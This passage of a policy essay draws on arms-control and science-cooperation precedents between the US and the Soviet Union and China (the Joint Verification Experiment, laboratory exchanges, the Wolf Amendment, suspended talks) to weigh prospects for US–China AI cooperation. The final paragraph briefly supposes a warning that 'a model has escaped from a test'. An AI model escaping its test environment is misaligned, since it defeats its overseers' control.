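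The first computer sale and the 1972 treaties a year later both followed from détente, the general easing of tension in those years, so their timing is not evidence that the sale led to the treaties. Trade and arms control also suffered together when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter refused all pending and future licences for technology exports to Moscow, and asked the Senate to delay its vote on a second treaty limiting long-range weapons.

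The events of 1987 are better evidence for insulation, because trade and arms control moved in opposite directions that year. A Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended any serious thought of loosening controls under President Reagan, though Marks thinks some loosening continued. In December 1987, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on medium-range missiles.

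Marks points out that the Soviet economy was isolated by choice, whereas US–China trade reached $690.6 billion in 2022. CoCom's export controls therefore interrupted few working relationships, while restrictions on China can break up research teams, supply chains and customer relationships that never existed with Moscow. The Cold War record probably understates the damage such restrictions do.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

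In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years neither ratified the treaty because they could not agree on how to measure a test. Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield, Y, from the magnitude of the shock, m, with a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The value of a depends on the rock. Hard rock at the Soviet test site in Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, carried shocks better than the rock in Nevada. An American analyst who used a value of a that was 0.35 too low would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 290-kiloton one.

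The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the two sides resolved this dispute. In 1987 weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva and proposed an experiment in which each country would explode one bomb and both would measure the explosion on site. The governments signed the agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1988. A Soviet team measured the American test in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team went to Semipalatinsk for the Soviet test in September. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

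The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, which put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that getting to know American physicists mattered more than the measurements. His account may be favorable because people tend to remember their successes warmly. The Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) also records that both delegations included intelligence agents. Still, the treaty was ratified, even though CoCom's embargo was in force throughout.

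The experiment gave away little, because knowing how large an explosion was does not tell anyone how to build a better bomb. In the AI equivalent, each country would train a model of an agreed size while engineers from the other country tried to measure the compute used. That would be harder to do safely, because a training run lasts weeks and visitors might learn something about the developer's methods.

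The experiment followed a political thaw rather than causing it. Gorbachev had been in power for three years, and both governments wanted a treaty. Private groups had also done some of the preparatory work. In April 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced a joint test of seismic monitoring in Nevada, using up to 15 tons of TNT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

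The laboratory partnerships that grew out of the experiment lasted more than 20 years. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Washington cut many joint activities but tried to shield nuclear security work from the dispute. That effort failed when Russia declined further help, partly because it had long considered the arrangement unequal, according to the Stanley Center.

### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

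American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began a similar partnership in the 1990s. In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to arrange contacts between the three US weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The resulting projects covered protecting nuclear materials, monitoring the nuclear test ban and controlling nuclear exports. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a workshop in Beijing in August 1997 that 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The US embassy called it the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

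Both sides feared leaks. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of shocks from mining to help monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests refused, because the data might help outsiders work out the yields of past explosions.

China had some reason to worry. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s and took home rock samples for his former colleagues to analyse. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later let the United States estimate the yields of Chinese nuclear tests more precisely.

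In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret information about American nuclear warheads, and that Chinese visits to American weapons laboratories made it easier to target the scientists there. The Energy Department's exchanges with China stopped as a result, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999).

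The exchanges are unlikely to have been the main route for any theft. The House Select Committee dated China's efforts to learn about small American warheads to the 1970s, about two decades before the programme began. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) objected that the committee had ignored the laboratories' safeguards. Di Capua had an interest in defending the laboratories, having worked at Livermore, one of those accused of carelessness. But the committee also acknowledged that the government had never properly weighed the exchanges' risks against their benefits, so Washington ended them without knowing whether they had done more harm than good.

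The exchanges had not resumed 15 years later, when Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported on a proposal to restart them. One American critic called the proposal a "Trojan Horse". Lora Saalman, a specialist in Asian security, said some US officials wanted to resume them but China, which had demanded an apology for the Cox Report, was reluctant.

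Civilian work recovered much better. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a joint demonstration of nuclear material security in Beijing in 2005, and better protection for seven sites with radioactive materials near 2008 Olympic venues. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. This work went through civilian agencies and guarded against theft by terrorists, so it exposed fewer military secrets.

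The laboratory exchanges are the case most like the present dispute over distillation. In both, American officials accused the Chinese institutions best qualified for safety work of stealing American technology. If the pattern holds, accusations of theft may keep researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot out of joint safety projects for longer than any one chip rule would, while civilian bodies with fewer secrets keep working together.

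### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Three months after the agreement on the training centre, Congress barred NASA, the US space agency, from using its money to work directly with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, the Virginia congressman behind the ban, cited espionage and human rights. NASA may make an exception if it first certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Congress has kept the ban, known as the Wolf Amendment, in its annual spending laws ever since.

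In 2013 NASA turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American scientists announced a boycott. NASA reversed the decision after Wolf himself pointed out that the law covered direct dealings with China, not conferences open to many countries. IEEE and NeurIPS later made much the same mistake.

NASA and China's space agency have continued to exchange safety information under the ban. In early 2021 they shared data on their spacecraft at Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said that China's agency had just warned NASA for the first time of a possible collision between satellites, and had offered to move its own. NASA had been sending such warnings to China for years.

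These warnings resemble the messages the AI incident channel is meant to carry, and they raise a similar problem of deciding how serious a danger must be to require a warning. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites owned by the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that the danger had been too small to require an emergency warning. But each country can track the other's satellites and check a warning for itself, which it could not easily do with a report about an AI model inside a private laboratory.

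The ban has probably prevented a good deal of joint science, though less than its critics sometimes suggest. When Congress passed it, China was already outside the International Space Station partnership and had begun planning its own station.

### Talks that Beijing suspended

Taiwan was the grievance in the two best-known cases of Beijing tying cooperation to a separate dispute. On 5 August 2022, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. This was two months before the United States imposed its first broad chip controls.

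China agreed to resume climate and military talks with the United States soon after Washington tightened its chip rules. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks in Bali on 14 November 2022, five weeks after the first chip controls. They agreed to restore the military talks at Woodside a year later, four weeks after the second round of controls. If Beijing had wanted to use either set of talks as leverage over chips, it could have kept those talks suspended.

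The nuclear arms talks followed a similar course. Officials met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such discussion since 2018 (Kimball, 2023). On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China gave up little by doing so, since American officials had been complaining for months that it had not responded to their proposals.

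Climate talks have also survived trade disputes. The United States put duties on Chinese solar panels in 2012, and two years later the two presidents jointly announced climate targets that helped produce the Paris Agreement. In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis" if the rest of the relationship was a desert. The two countries still issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November.

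The case of General Li Shangfu fits much better with the view that restrictions harm cooperation. In 2018 Washington put him on the SDN list because the military department he headed had bought Russian weapons. Li became defence minister in March 2023, and Beijing refused to let him meet his American counterpart in Singapore that June while the sanctions remained. China removed him from office in October, a few weeks before the two presidents agreed to restore military talks. Unlike a general limit on technology, this sanction targeted an official who was needed for the talks. If Washington put the head of a Chinese AI agency on the same list, the AI dialogue could face the same obstacle.

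### What separates the cases

| Case | Rough parity | Leaders' interest | Legal ban on contact | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet arms treaties | Yes, by the early 1970s | High in the early 1970s and after 1985 | No | High for missiles; satellites could count launch sites | Major treaties in 1972 and 1987 |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes | High | No | Low until the experiment | Treaty ratified in 1990 |
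| US–China laboratory exchanges | No | Low in Washington after 1999 | No, but Washington stopped the programme | Not needed | Not resumed by 2014 |
| NASA and China | No in 2011 | Varied | Yes | High for satellite positions | Collision warnings, little joint science |
| US–China climate talks | Not needed | High under Obama and Biden | No | Moderate | Resumed after three months |
| US–China nuclear arms talks | No | Low in Beijing | No | Not tested | Suspended after one round |

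Legal bans last much longer than political suspensions. China's leaders resumed the climate talks after three months and the military talks after fifteen, because this required only a decision by the two presidents. The Wolf Amendment, a legal ban, has lasted 15 years, through several changes of president. The National Science Foundation's new policy on restricted entities therefore deserves at least as much attention as any future cancellation of talks.

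Parity matters most for agreements that limit what each side may have. In 2024, China had about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 3,700. The Belfer Center's *Opportunities for U.S.–China Nuclear Tension‑Reduction* calls it understandable that China rejects treaties that would make its inferiority permanent. In AI, China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power, so Beijing could more easily accept common rules for testing models than a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips.

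Leaders' interest seems to matter in every case, but it is hard to measure separately from success. In the China Focus essay, Li argues that climate cooperation, unlike the unofficial AI dialogues, depended on support from top leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew it. The new official AI dialogue is more like climate cooperation, and could be just as vulnerable to a change of president.

### Whether AI is too commercial and too fast

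Sullivan gives several reasons to doubt that arms control is a good guide to AI. Inspectors cannot count algorithms as they can missiles, or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. The line between peaceful and dangerous uses is also less clear, since a single model may serve both. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems and release new ones every few months, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons and took years to replace them.

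Computer sales to Moscow in the 1970s answer part of this objection. Private companies sold machines that could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons, and they supplied and paid for the inspectors. Negotiations can also move quickly once leaders want a result. The test limit had been deadlocked for 14 years, but the first explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment took place less than three months after the agreement was signed.

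The rapid growth of computing speed remains a serious problem for any fixed limit on computing power. A 150-kiloton explosion was the same size in 1990 as in 1974, but computers keep getting faster. The computer policy of 1974 reserved its closest scrutiny for machines that could process more than 32 million bits a second. A single H200 chip handles roughly 500 million times as much, although the measures are not identical. A treaty built around the 1974 figure would have become useless within a few years, and the same could happen to a limit on AI compute unless the parties kept revising it.

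Warnings and procedures go out of date more slowly, because a message that one satellite may hit another, or that a model has escaped from a test, needs the same basic contents whatever the technology. The nuclear precedents are therefore a better guide to the incident channel than to a cap on training. This is particularly true for dangers from terrorists or accidents, on which American and Chinese nuclear experts worked together longest.
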